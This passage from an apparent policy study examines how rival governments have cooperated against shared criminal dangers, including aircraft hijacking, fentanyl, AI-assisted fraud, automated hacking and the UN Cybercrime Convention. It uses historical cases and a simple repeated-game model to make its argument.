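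The timing suggests that the loss of its own planes changed the Soviet position, but there were other possible causes. In September Palestinian militants had seized several Western airliners, which increased international support for a treaty. The Soviet government also had a motive that Western governments did not share, which was to stop its citizens from leaving. In the same month as the vote, it tried a group of Soviet Jews for planning to take a plane from Leningrad to Israel. JTA's *USSR Anti-hijacking Law Decreed Two Years After Leningrad Trial* reports that the law the Soviet Union later adopted carried the death penalty for hijackings that caused death or serious injury, and also covered foreign planes landed on Soviet soil.

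Rivalry did not reliably predict which states would help. An assessment in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976* lists France, an American ally, among the countries that had resisted effective rules, in its case to protect its ties with the Third World. Other governments supported action in theory but were reluctant to pay for it. The United States itself later sheltered the Brazinskases, who arrived after Turkey freed them, and refused to return them to the Soviet Union.

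### The memorandum of 1973

Cuba did not sign the Hague Convention, but criminal hijackers made it more willing to make a deal with Washington. On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways plane with 31 passengers and crew, demanded 10 million dollars and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear plant in Tennessee. They shot the co-pilot, collected about 2 million dollars and flew to Havana, where Cuba arrested them. They had no interest in the revolution and had chosen Cuba because it would not extradite them. Vallimarescu (1973), in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff*, told the White House that the latest hijackers were "of a clearly criminal nature" and that Cuba had then offered to talk. Castro had also given up trying to spread revolution by force in Latin America and wanted better relations with its governments, whose planes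 were also being hijacked to Havana.

The two countries had no diplomatic relations, so they exchanged notes through the Swiss and Czechoslovak embassies on 15 February 1973. The *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (United Nations, 1974) required each country to return anyone who brought a stolen plane or boat to its territory, or to try that person for the offence with the heaviest penalty. A government could be lenient only if the hijacker was wanted by the other country for strictly political reasons, was in real and imminent danger of death, had no other way to escape, and had not hurt anyone or demanded money.

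Cuba also gained a promise it had wanted for years. Each government would put on trial, "with a view to severe punishment", anyone who used its territory to prepare armed attacks on the other country or its ships and planes. In practice, this applied to Cuban exiles in Florida. The agreement covered only future acts, so neither government had to return people it had already taken in. Its term was five years, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

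Hijackings to Cuba almost stopped in 1973, but the memorandum was only partly responsible, because American airports had begun searching all passengers that January. Cuba did not return a single hijacker while the memorandum was in force (Leich 1983, *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*). It could also comply by prosecuting hijackers itself, and few people would hijack a plane to Cuba if they expected to be imprisoned there.

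Nixon made sure that the deal would not lead to a wider thaw. The U.S. State Department's *Circular telegram 43380 From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Posts* ordered American ambassadors to assure other governments that the United States still supported sanctions on Cuba.

### The airliner bombing

The memorandum stayed in force after Cuba intervened in Angola in late 1975, even though the intervention ended secret talks between the two governments on improving relations. Violence by Cuban exiles later brought the memorandum to an end. In April 1976 attackers with a machine gun killed a Cuban fisherman in the Straits of Florida, and exiles in Miami claimed responsibility. NZPA-Reuter's *Threat to U.S.-Cuba agreement* reported that Castro had warned he would end the agreement if such attacks continued and the attackers escaped serious punishment.

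That summer the governments also disagreed over four boats that Cubans had taken to reach the United States. Cuba wanted the people on board punished. The U.S. State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* offered to return two small dinghies and said the other boats had never entered American waters. It added that the United States needed to do nothing more because nobody had used firearms or threats. Washington read the memorandum as a rule against violent hijacking, while Havana relied on its wording about anyone who "removes" or "appropriates" a vessel.

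On 6 October 1976 a Cuban exile group bombed a Cuban airliner, killing all 73 people on board, including the national fencing team. According to Kami (2017), in *The Limits of Dialogue*, Castro accused the CIA of involvement at a memorial service attended by a million people. On 15 October he gave notice that Cuba was leaving the agreement. The U.S. State Department denied any U.S. involvement in the bombing and called the withdrawal "unjustified and arbitrary". The agreement expired on 15 April 1977.

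The dispute behind Castro's decision was partly about the agreement itself. The American promise to punish armed exiles was half of the bargain, and Cuba thought the United States had broken that promise.

### After the agreement

The United States and Cuba kept cooperating on aircraft hijackings without an agreement. *Memorandum From Attorney General Civiletti to President Carter* advised that an honest attempt to prosecute people who hijacked Cuban boats would help maintain Cuba's cooperation over planes. It also warned that juries in southern Florida sympathised with refugees and would rarely convict. An American government could therefore fail to keep its side of a bargain even if it wanted to keep it.

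In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left for the United States from the port of Mariel, and some soon wanted to go home. By mid-September about two dozen hijackers had flown to Cuba that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuba slams door on refugee-skyjackers* (1980) reported that on 16 September Cuba threatened hijackers with severe penalties or extradition. Within hours two men doused part of a Delta airliner with petrol and forced it to Havana. Cuba sent them back to the United States to face charges, according to the Monitor's *Havana follows through in punishing skyjacking* (1980).

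Cuba returned no hijackers while the agreement was in force, but it did return hijackers three years after the agreement lapsed. By then it had a stronger reason, because it did not want the refugees back. Leich records that in June 1983 Cuba also answered an American request for information with a list of hijackers' names and sentences.

Each country kept sheltering people the other wanted. OUPblog names members of the Black Panther Party and another black nationalist group who settled in Havana after hijacking planes. It also notes that a 1966 American law gave Cubans who reached the United States a quick route to residence, however they had travelled. Luis Posada Carriles, whom Cuba accused of planning the airliner bombing, denied it and spent his last years in Florida.

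### Why the haven's losses matter

A repeated game explains why the same governments refused a deal in 1961 and wanted one in 1972. Each year, a government either acts against offenders who harm its rival or shelters them. Let T be its payoff from sheltering them while the other side acts, R its payoff when both act, and P its payoff when neither does. Suppose each government acts until the other shelters offenders, then stops acting for good.

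A government that keeps its word gets R every year. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later year. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping its word pays if

R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w)

which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If w is 0.5, both choices are worth 6 in total. The threshold changes if the offenders treat the two countries differently.

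| Situation of the haven | T | R | P | Lowest w at which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders harm both countries | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Offenders spare the haven | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| The haven profits while the other side acts | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Offenders spare the haven, which also profits | 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.91 |

A state that harbors offenders who don't attack it loses little if police cooperation collapses, so the threat of collapse hardly deters it from cheating. Governments that tolerate ransomware gangs are often in this position. A state that profits from the offenders it harbors also has more to gain from cheating at the start.

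The weight w depends on both a government's patience and the chance that cooperation will last. If a government values next year at 90 per cent of this year but sees only a 70 per cent chance that cooperation will still exist, w is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is high enough to sustain cooperation when offenders harm both countries, but too low in the other three situations. A political crisis lowers the chance that cooperation will last, so it should end one-sided arrangements first.

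In 1961 the United States was a haven for hijackers. It lost few planes itself and welcomed refugees as proof that communism had failed. By 1972 it was losing far more planes, so its P had fallen. Cuba's P also fell once the hijackers arriving there were armed extortionists rather than admirers. Cooperation requires both governments to pass the threshold at the same time, which helps explain why Cuba's offer in 1961 and the American offer in 1969 failed.

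The model assumes that the two sides agree on what counts as cheating. The United States and Cuba disagreed about this in their 1976 dispute over the boats, so each could believe that it had kept its word. The players in the model also stop cooperating permanently after a breakdown, which the United States and Cuba did not do.

### Fentanyl and linkage

Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year but very few people in China, so unlike hijacking, it is barely a shared danger. Chinese companies have supplied a large share of the fentanyl and, later, of its ingredients. Because the Chinese government gains little at home from stopping them, both governments have used linkage, making cooperation in one field depend on concessions in another.

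China's cooperation on fentanyl was linked to trade from the start. In December 2018, during a trade war, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump at a dinner in Buenos Aires that China would control all forms of fentanyl, and Trump postponed a rise in tariffs. The controls took effect on 1 May 2019 and covered the whole class of drugs. Before then, a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was not yet illegal. In November 2019 a Chinese court sentenced nine people for smuggling fentanyl to the United States, after a joint investigation that began with an American tip.

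Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China nearly stopped, but Chinese firms sold the ingredients to Mexican criminal groups, which made the drug and smuggled it into the United States. In 2020 the United States put a forensic institute of China's police ministry on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang. The institute was part of China's system for identifying drugs, and Beijing complained that the listing damaged cooperation.

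On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended talks with the United States on narcotics, along with cooperation on cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. The fentanyl problem had not changed, but China was using its help against a drug that was killing Americans as leverage in a dispute over territory. China agreed to resume cooperation on narcotics when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023, and the United States took a Chinese forensic institute off its trade blacklist. A joint working group first met in January 2024, and that September China placed controls on three more fentanyl ingredients.

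Trump then used linkage against China. In February 2025 he put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods because of fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. China retaliated with tariffs on American farm products and called the drug an American problem, but in July it banned nitazenes, another family of strong opioids. On 30 October Trump and Xi made a deal in South Korea. The United States halved the fentanyl tariff, and in November China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

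In the game, a tariff might make China more willing to cooperate. Suppose fentanyl largely spares China, so that P is 2.5 and the threshold is 0.8. A tariff that costs China 1.5 in every year without cooperation lowers P to 1 and the threshold to 0.5. But if the tariff stays in place whatever China does, it lowers T, R and P by the same amount, and the threshold remains 0.8. For the tariff to work, China therefore has to believe that cooperation will bring relief. The deal of October 2025 gave it half of that relief.

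In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff did not authorise tariffs, but cooperation continued. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) reported in July that the two countries had solved smuggling cases together that year and cut off trafficking routes between them. The United States had handed over two suspects, one of them wanted for drug smuggling, and China had returned an American fugitive. The report also mentioned joint raids on fraud gangs in Dubai. These claims come from the Chinese police ministry, and the report doesn't give the amounts of drugs seized. They also don't show that China would cooperate without linkage, because Washington still had other tariffs it could raise or lower.

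The American death figures, which come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, do not follow the history of cooperation closely.

| Year | US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl | US-China cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 31,000 | Xi promises controls in December |
| 2019 | About 36,000 | China bans fentanyl as a class |
| 2020 | About 57,000 | Continues, with disputes |
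| 2021 | About 71,000 | Continues, with disputes |
| 2022 | About 74,000 | China suspends it in August |
| 2023 | About 73,000 | Resumes in November |
| 2024 | About 48,000 | Working group meets; new controls |

China's clearest concession was the 2019 controls, but deaths doubled in the three years after them. The controls changed the route fentanyl took to Americans but did not reduce the supply for long. Deaths began to fall around the middle of 2023, while China was still refusing talks, so the working group cannot have started the decline.

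China may still deserve some credit. The drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and several colleagues argued in early 2026 that fentanyl had become scarce, citing a drop in its purity and a fall in Canadian deaths at about the same time. They thought one possible cause was Chinese action against suppliers of ingredients. If so, China may have acted on its own before it resumed formal cooperation. Other explanations for the fall in deaths include wider use of naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, and the earlier deaths of many of the people most at risk, so nobody yet knows how many lives Chinese measures have saved.

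### The three verdicts

| Case | Did the danger start it? | Did it survive a crisis? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German police union | Yes, soon after Austria and Prussia had nearly fought | It survived years of tension but not the war of 1866 | To ordinary crime |
| Anti-anarchist agreements | Yes, but several victims stayed out | Only among allies after 1914 | To general police methods |
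| US-Cuba hijacking agreement | Yes, once both countries were suffering | It survived Angola but not the airliner bombing; informal help continued | Hardly |
| US-China work on fentanyl | Only for the United States; China responded to linkage | No, China suspended it in 2022 | No clear evidence |

The hijacking case is the best evidence that a shared danger can bring enemies to an agreement, because the same two governments had failed to agree when hijackings hurt only one of them. The fentanyl case shows that tying cooperation to other issues can partly replace a shared danger.

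The hijacking agreement meets the minimum standard for durable cooperation because it survived the quarrel over Angola. It broke down when one side believed the other was sheltering murderers. Cooperation on fentanyl fails that standard because China withdrew it over an unrelated dispute. Linkage had made withdrawing easier by getting both governments used to treating police work as something to trade.

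The police union's cooperation spread to new kinds of crime, but cooperation did not make the rivals less hostile in any of the four cases. The contacts over hijacking gave President Jimmy Carter's government a channel for wider talks with Cuba in 1977, but those talks failed to restore normal relations, mainly because the two countries were on opposite sides in Africa.

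## AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks

The United States and Cuba agreed on hijacking only after hijackers had become a nuisance to both countries, as they had by 1972. Fraud is now a similar shared problem, since gangs steal from people in the United States, China and Russia alike. Hacking is closer to hijacking in 1961, because governments still have a use for some hackers. AI gives rival governments more reason to act against both crimes by making them easier to commit, but it does not make those hackers less useful.

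### What AI changes in fraud

Large-scale online fraud used to need many people who could chat in the victim's language. Gangs in Southeast Asia found them by luring workers with false job offers, locking them in "scam centres" and forcing them to befriend and defraud strangers online. According to Interpol's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), hundreds of thousands of people work in such centres, many of them captives from nearly 80 countries.

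Scammers use language models for much of this work. A worker who knows no English can now hold several convincing conversations with English-speaking victims at once. Other tools imitate particular people. Interpol reports that criminals can clone a voice from ten seconds of recorded speech, and that they sell false-identity kits that include a talking video image. Some send parents an AI-generated picture of their child as a hostage and demand a ransom, although the child is safe. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers posing as its staff were using AI-generated videos to defraud people who had already lost money to a scam.

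Interpol cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis that fraud with AI is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without it. AI may not cause the whole difference, because the most successful gangs are probably also the most likely to buy good tools.

Gangs of Chinese speakers once defrauded mainly other Chinese speakers, but AI has removed the language barrier, so they can now defraud almost anyone. This gives rival powers more reason to see fraud as a shared danger. But it also makes it easier for a gang to avoid targeting people in whichever country is most likely to arrest its members.

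### What the United States, China and Russia lose

The FBI's complaint centre first counted fraud involving AI separately in its figures for 2025. The figures used here come from PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Chinese figures come from China Daily's *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* and Yang's *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (2026). The two estimates for Russia are very different. One is from the Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026), and the other is from the state-owned bank Sberbank, as reported by the news agency TASS.

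| Country | What the figure measures | 2025 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losses from all online crime that victims reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | Up 26% |
| United States | The part of those losses in complaints that mentioned AI | $893 million | First year counted |
| China | Telecom and online fraud cases that police solved | 258,000 | All cases fell year on year from October 2025 to May 2026 |
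| Russia | Thefts from bank customers, by the central bank's count | 29.3 billion roubles (about $0.4 billion) | Up 6.4% |
| Russia | Sberbank's estimate of all stolen funds | 280–285 billion roubles (about $3.7 billion) | Slightly down |

Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4 per cent of the American cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The average loss in those complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. They accounted for a larger share of losses from investment scams, $632 million out of $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low. Victims who don't realise that a voice was cloned cannot report that AI was used. Even so, most of the fraud that police currently investigate would exist without AI.

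The three countries do not seem to suffer equally from fraud. Reported losses came to about $60 per American, compared with $3 per Russian by the central bank's estimate or $26 by Sberbank's. The central bank counts only transfers that customers did not authorise, so Sberbank's figure probably includes money that victims handed over in other ways. Russian officials blame call centres in Ukraine for much of the fraud and so regard it partly as an act of war, which makes it a poor basis for cooperation with Ukraine's supporters.

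The Chinese figures count cases rather than losses, so the same comparison isn't possible, but Chinese victims face the same methods. OECD's *AI Misuse and Fraud Prevention in China's Financial and Social Platforms* (2026) describes deepfakes that impersonated financial analysts and got past identity checks. MLex's *China strengthens AI crime crackdown, deepens global telecom fraud fight* (2026) reports that officials at a July 2026 police briefing promised new tools for detecting AI-enabled crime and new laws against it.

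Fraud in China has been falling while American losses have risen. Americans over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, up 37 per cent, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. A US congressional commission argued in 2025 that the two trends were connected because China had cracked down mainly on gangs that targeted Chinese people, which encouraged other gangs to target Americans. The argument is plausible, but American losses had been growing since at least 2020, well before China's large campaigns in Myanmar began in 2023.

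If the commission is right, rival countries that act separately can harm each other, because each country's defences push gangs toward the other. The country with weaker defences has a strong reason to ask for joint action, but the one with stronger defences has less reason to agree.

### The Dubai raids

In April 2026 police in Dubai raided nine scam centres and arrested 275 people, and Thai police arrested one more. Dubai's police led the operation, and the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security took part. Zhou reports in *US and China in ‘unprecedented’ cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* that three criminal syndicates ran the centres and that most of the people arrested came from Southeast Asia.

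The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes the American part of the operation. FBI agents in San Diego opened an investigation in 2025, interviewed victims and analysed cryptocurrency records, with help from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The evidence led them to Dubai. Neither the IRS nor Xinhua explained what the Chinese police supplied.

American prosecutors charged six people with fraud. Four, a Burmese national and three Indonesians, were in custody, and two were at large. According to the charges, the gangs won victims' trust through friendship or romance, then persuaded them to invest in fake platforms. American officials did not mention AI when they announced the charges, so the case is evidence about cooperation on fraud in general.

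The operation may also have involved less cooperation than the announcements suggested. The IRS wrote that Dubai's police acted through a "parallel investigation", which places the case between an exchange of information and a joint operation on the scale used earlier. The number of arrests is also a poor measure of success. According to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai*, the Justice Department did not say what happened to the people arrested, and workers in scam centres are often held against their will.

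Fraud prompted the American investigation, but better relations between the United States and China probably helped make it a joint one. The two presidents had reached their deal on tariffs and fentanyl the previous October, and Donald Trump was preparing to visit Beijing. Cooperation was also easy because Dubai's police could arrest suspects without either country having to admit the other's officers, and because the main defendants were neither American nor Chinese. The cooperation has not yet been tested by a crisis.

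### The alliance of 46 countries and the disputed bitcoin

In September 2026 China founded the International Alliance Combating Telecom and Cyber Fraud, with 46 member countries. About three-quarters of United Nations members are outside it. Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026) does not list the alliance's members and mentions the United States only in connection with Dubai.

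China has practical reasons for wanting such an alliance. Raids in Southeast Asia have pushed gangs into the Middle East, Africa and Central America, where China has fewer police contacts. Madagascar invited Chinese officers to help police gangs that had moved there, and in September it sent the first 50 suspects to China. Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and several other countries had already helped China arrest and bring home more than 20,000 suspects in 2026.

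Some American officials accuse Beijing of using raids on scam centres to tighten its control over countries such as Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, The Record reports. A government that relies on Chinese police may find it harder to oppose China on other matters. Other countries could not keep Chinese patrols away from Somalia, but the United States can decline to join a police alliance and set up its own arrangements. The two rivals might then both fight fraud energetically while competing for partners, suspects and evidence.

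The United States and China already compete over one suspect's case. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam centres that used forced labour. They also asked a court to let the United States keep about 127,000 bitcoin it already held, then worth some $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. The following month a Chinese state cybersecurity agency suggested that American government hackers had stolen the coins in 2020. In January 2026 Cambodia handed Chen to China rather than to the United States, as China Daily (2026) reported.

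China therefore had Chen in custody, while the United States had the bitcoin. Both governments accuse Chen of fraud, but they disagree about who should try him and whose victims should receive the bitcoin. Any bitcoin that goes to American victims is unavailable to Chinese victims, so this part of the case is a dispute over relative gains. The two governments could divide the bitcoin according to each country's losses, but they would have to trust each other's lists of victims. Whichever government questions Chen may also learn which officials he paid, and it would have little reason to share that information.

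### Automated hacking in late 2026

AI agents have changed hacking mainly by making it faster. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to the NCSC, programs that let AI agents search networks for weaknesses are widely available, and attackers combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. It said the agents search thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

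The NCSC also gave reasons not to exaggerate the change. It had not seen attackers use any new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. The agents are also easy to detect for now because they make so many attempts.

The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December about attacks on governments, police forces and infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims or culprits. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, quotes the bureau's view that ARTEX, a widely used tool, is part of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the American agency that protects civilian networks had already dealt with "numerous" such incidents.

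American, Chinese and Russian losses from fraud can be roughly compared, but no count of attacks by country makes this possible for hacking. A more basic problem is identifying the attacker. The FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, so a victim who finds traces of the tool cannot tell from them whether the attacker was a thief or a foreign government. That makes it harder to treat the attack as a shared danger.

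### The ransomware talks of 2021

The United States and Russia once tried to police hackers together. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment to unlock them. Many ransomware gangs operate from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and their programs often check a computer's language settings to avoid victims there. In May 2021, an attack by one such gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. Weeks later, another gang, REvil, extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS.

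President Joe Biden raised the attacks with President Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June. He gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits, and the two agreed that experts from both sides would meet. On 2 July REvil struck again through the software company Kaseya and harmed up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later and demanded action. The experts met several times that year, and American officials passed on information about suspects in Russia.

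On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. This was more than most observers had expected from Moscow. But Russia had massed over 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day the arrests were announced. Some analysts suspected that the arrests were meant to show Washington what it would lose by opposing an invasion.

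Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the talks ended. In April a Russian official complained that Washington had closed the channel. Russian courts later convicted eight of the suspects, but for offences that mainly involved stolen payment cards. Four received prison terms of four and a half to six years in 2024, and the other four went free in 2025 because they had already spent long enough in custody.

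Ransomware prompted these talks, although only the United States felt seriously threatened by it. The cooperation led to arrests within about seven months, but it broke down in its first serious crisis and never extended to other issues. The repeated-game model in the section on hijacking would predict this outcome when a state shelters offenders who do not attack it.

### Why governments protect hackers

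Hackers, unlike fraudsters, are useful to intelligence services. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with paying criminals to break into Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. The officers worked in the FSB unit that was the FBI's contact in Moscow for cybercrime. An American investigator who sent that unit evidence about a hacker might therefore have been warning the hacker's employer.

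The United States has a similar problem with China. In March 2025 it charged two officers of the Ministry of Public Security with directing hackers employed by a private company, i-Soon, whose targets included Chinese dissidents in the United States. The FBI worked with the same ministry on the Dubai raids a year later. The two police forces can apparently cooperate on fraud despite their conflict over hacking, but they seem very unlikely to cooperate in investigating a hacker who might work for one of them. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 describes state-sponsored hackers and ransomware groups as parts of one threat.

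American intelligence agencies also hack foreign governments, and they sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can exploit them. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 showed how this can create a shared danger. It spread through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had exploited until somebody stole and published its tools. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, including some at Russia's interior ministry, Chinese petrol stations and British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, while Putin blamed American intelligence for creating the tool. The attack led to no lasting cooperation between the countries it had harmed.

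A government that discovers a software flaw has to choose between using it and having it fixed. Suppose the flaw yields intelligence worth 2 a year until criminals find it and do damage worth 10 at home. If they take ten years to find it, keeping the flaw secret is worth 2 × 10 − 10 = 10. If they take only two years, secrecy is worth 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, and the government is better off having the flaw fixed immediately.

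AI probably shortens the time it takes criminals to find a flaw. It also helps software makers, as the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in a speech (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. If secret flaws lose their value faster, governments have less reason to hoard them.

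Fixing software flaws would make both the United States and China safer, but each would mostly do this on its own. When an American company fixes its software, Chinese users get the fix without any agreement between the governments. Telling a rival about a flaw before it has been fixed is much riskier. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning of them, and many Western experts fear that Chinese intelligence uses these reports to attack others.

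### Control at source

Governments that cannot agree to arrest hackers might still agree to keep dangerous tools from them. China's fentanyl controls took a similar approach by restricting what Chinese companies could sell. A company that offers an AI model through its own website can likewise refuse a criminal's requests or close their account.

Open-weight models can't be controlled by cutting off supply, because a hacker needs to download a model only once. Drug makers, by contrast, need new deliveries of chemicals every month, so a supplier can hurt them at any time by refusing to sell. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the release of open-weight models as one way groups outside government could obtain very capable AI, but it does not predict when this might happen.

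ARTEX is an attack tool rather than a model, but its history shows how little a recall can achieve. Its developers released it openly in July 2026 for testing network defences, and criminals were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 copies visible on the internet up to 24 November, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the copies belonged to security researchers.

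Controls on future models could still help, since a model that is dangerous this year will be weak compared with later ones. But the "safety arbitrage" that Chan described is a greater problem with open models, because a single release in the United States, China or a third country can supply criminals everywhere. Developers may also lose customers if their own government restricts them.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

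Russia began the most ambitious attempt to bring rival powers under common rules on cybercrime. Since 2001 the main treaty on the subject had been the Budapest Convention, which European governments drew up with the United States and a few others. Russia refused to join, partly because the convention lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. In December 2019, at Russia's urging, the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a new treaty. The United States and the European Union's members voted against it.

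Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains that Moscow also wanted the treaty to cover subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals mainly with hacking and fraud. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. Although Russia had asked for the treaty, it objects to parts of the text and plans to ratify it with reservations.

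Members of the UN Convention against Cybercrime must criminalize acts including hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. They must also collect and share electronic evidence and maintain a 24-hour contact point. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* describes these duties as international standards. However, a government can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, and rivals could use that exception often.

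Human rights groups object most strongly to the rules on evidence. Members must share evidence on any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it involved no hacking. Some countries impose such sentences for criticising the government or for homosexuality. A member may refuse to help if it believes that the other is pursuing someone for political opinions, but it is not required to. During the negotiations Iran tried to remove several human rights safeguards but was outvoted. Countries have long had a similar dispute over the political-offence exception in extradition, but it now extends to requests for a suspect's messages.

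Governments have signed the UN cybercrime treaty faster than they have ratified it. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) quoted a Russian official putting the number at 95 a year later. China and Russia signed, but the United States did not, and told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

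The UN Convention against Cybercrime takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). In April 2026, Vietnam became only the third country to ratify it, after Qatar and Azerbaijan, Viet Nam News reported. In late November, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) still called the treaty untested in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. Governments had failed in January to agree on how far civil society groups could take part in the treaty's meetings.

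They will meet again in January 2027 to consider an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another chance for Russia to seek control over information. Such fears make the United States less likely to join. Unless it does, the convention cannot govern its police cooperation with China. The two countries have had a bilateral agreement on legal assistance since 2001 but have no extradition treaty.

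### Fraud and hacking against the historical conditions

The historical cases suggest that rivals can work together against a danger at home under six conditions. The danger harms both sides, as polio harmed both superpowers, and neither side profits from it, as no navy off Somalia made money from the pirates. Both sides see the people involved as criminals, which made extortionists easier for the United States and Cuba to deal with than refugees. They can cooperate without revealing secrets, as the warships off Somalia did when they shared their positions. Both can claim credit, as the superpowers did for eradicating smallpox through the WHO. Finally, they keep their cooperation separate from other disputes, unlike China's help against fentanyl, which stopped when Beijing linked it to Taiwan.

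| Condition | Fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals suffer equally | Partly: all suffer, but Americans report higher losses | No for ransomware between the US and Russia; unclear for the US and China |
| Neither profits from the offenders | Mostly, although local officials and investors may | No, intelligence services employ some of them |
| They agree on who is a criminal | Yes, but they compete for suspects and money | Only for hackers with no link to a state |
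| Joint action reveals few secrets | Yes | No |
| They can work through a third party | Yes | Barely |
| Other disputes cannot interrupt the work | No | No |

The weakest part of the case for cooperation on fraud is the claim that the Chinese government doesn't profit from it overall. Chinese gangs own most of the scam centres in Southeast Asia, and several American government experts told The Record that money from the centres mixes with money from Chinese state-backed investment projects. If so, some people close to the Chinese state gain from fraud. But the central government has brought tens of thousands of suspects home for trial and presents falling fraud as an achievement, so it seems to lose more from the gangs than it gains. It might have less reason to act against a gang that robbed only foreigners.

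Secrecy hinders cooperation much less in fraud cases than in hacking cases. Police use an Interpol system to ask other countries to stop suspicious payments, and it handled more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025. These requests need to reveal little more than an account, a sum and a date, but a request for help catching a hacker may reveal what an intelligence service can see inside foreign networks.

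Interpol could also act as a third party for the United States and China, which are both members. Interpol says more than 1,300 people from governments, companies and civil society attended the fraud summit it held with the UN's drugs and crime office in March 2026. Its rule against political cases does little to hinder fraud work, but it can be an obstacle in hacking cases, because a government can call almost any suspect a spy or a political target.

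Fraud clearly fails only one test for cooperation, which is protection from other disputes. When China broke off cooperation with the United States over Taiwan, it included cross-border crime in general as well as narcotics, and it could do so again. Publicity, which the German police union avoided, may increase this risk. The FBI's director praised the Dubai operation on social media as "unprecedented". Leaders who advertise cooperation before a summit can withdraw it when they quarrel. Routine requests between bank investigators would attract less attention, and both countries would be worse off if the requests stopped.

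Hacking does not meet most of the conditions for cooperation, but some ransomware hurts both the United States and China. In November 2023 the LockBit gang attacked the American branch of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trade in US government bonds. LockBit's members were mostly Russian speakers, and neither Washington nor Beijing had any obvious use for them. Police from about ten countries seized the gang's computers three months later, but China did not take part.

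## The US-China talks on AI risks

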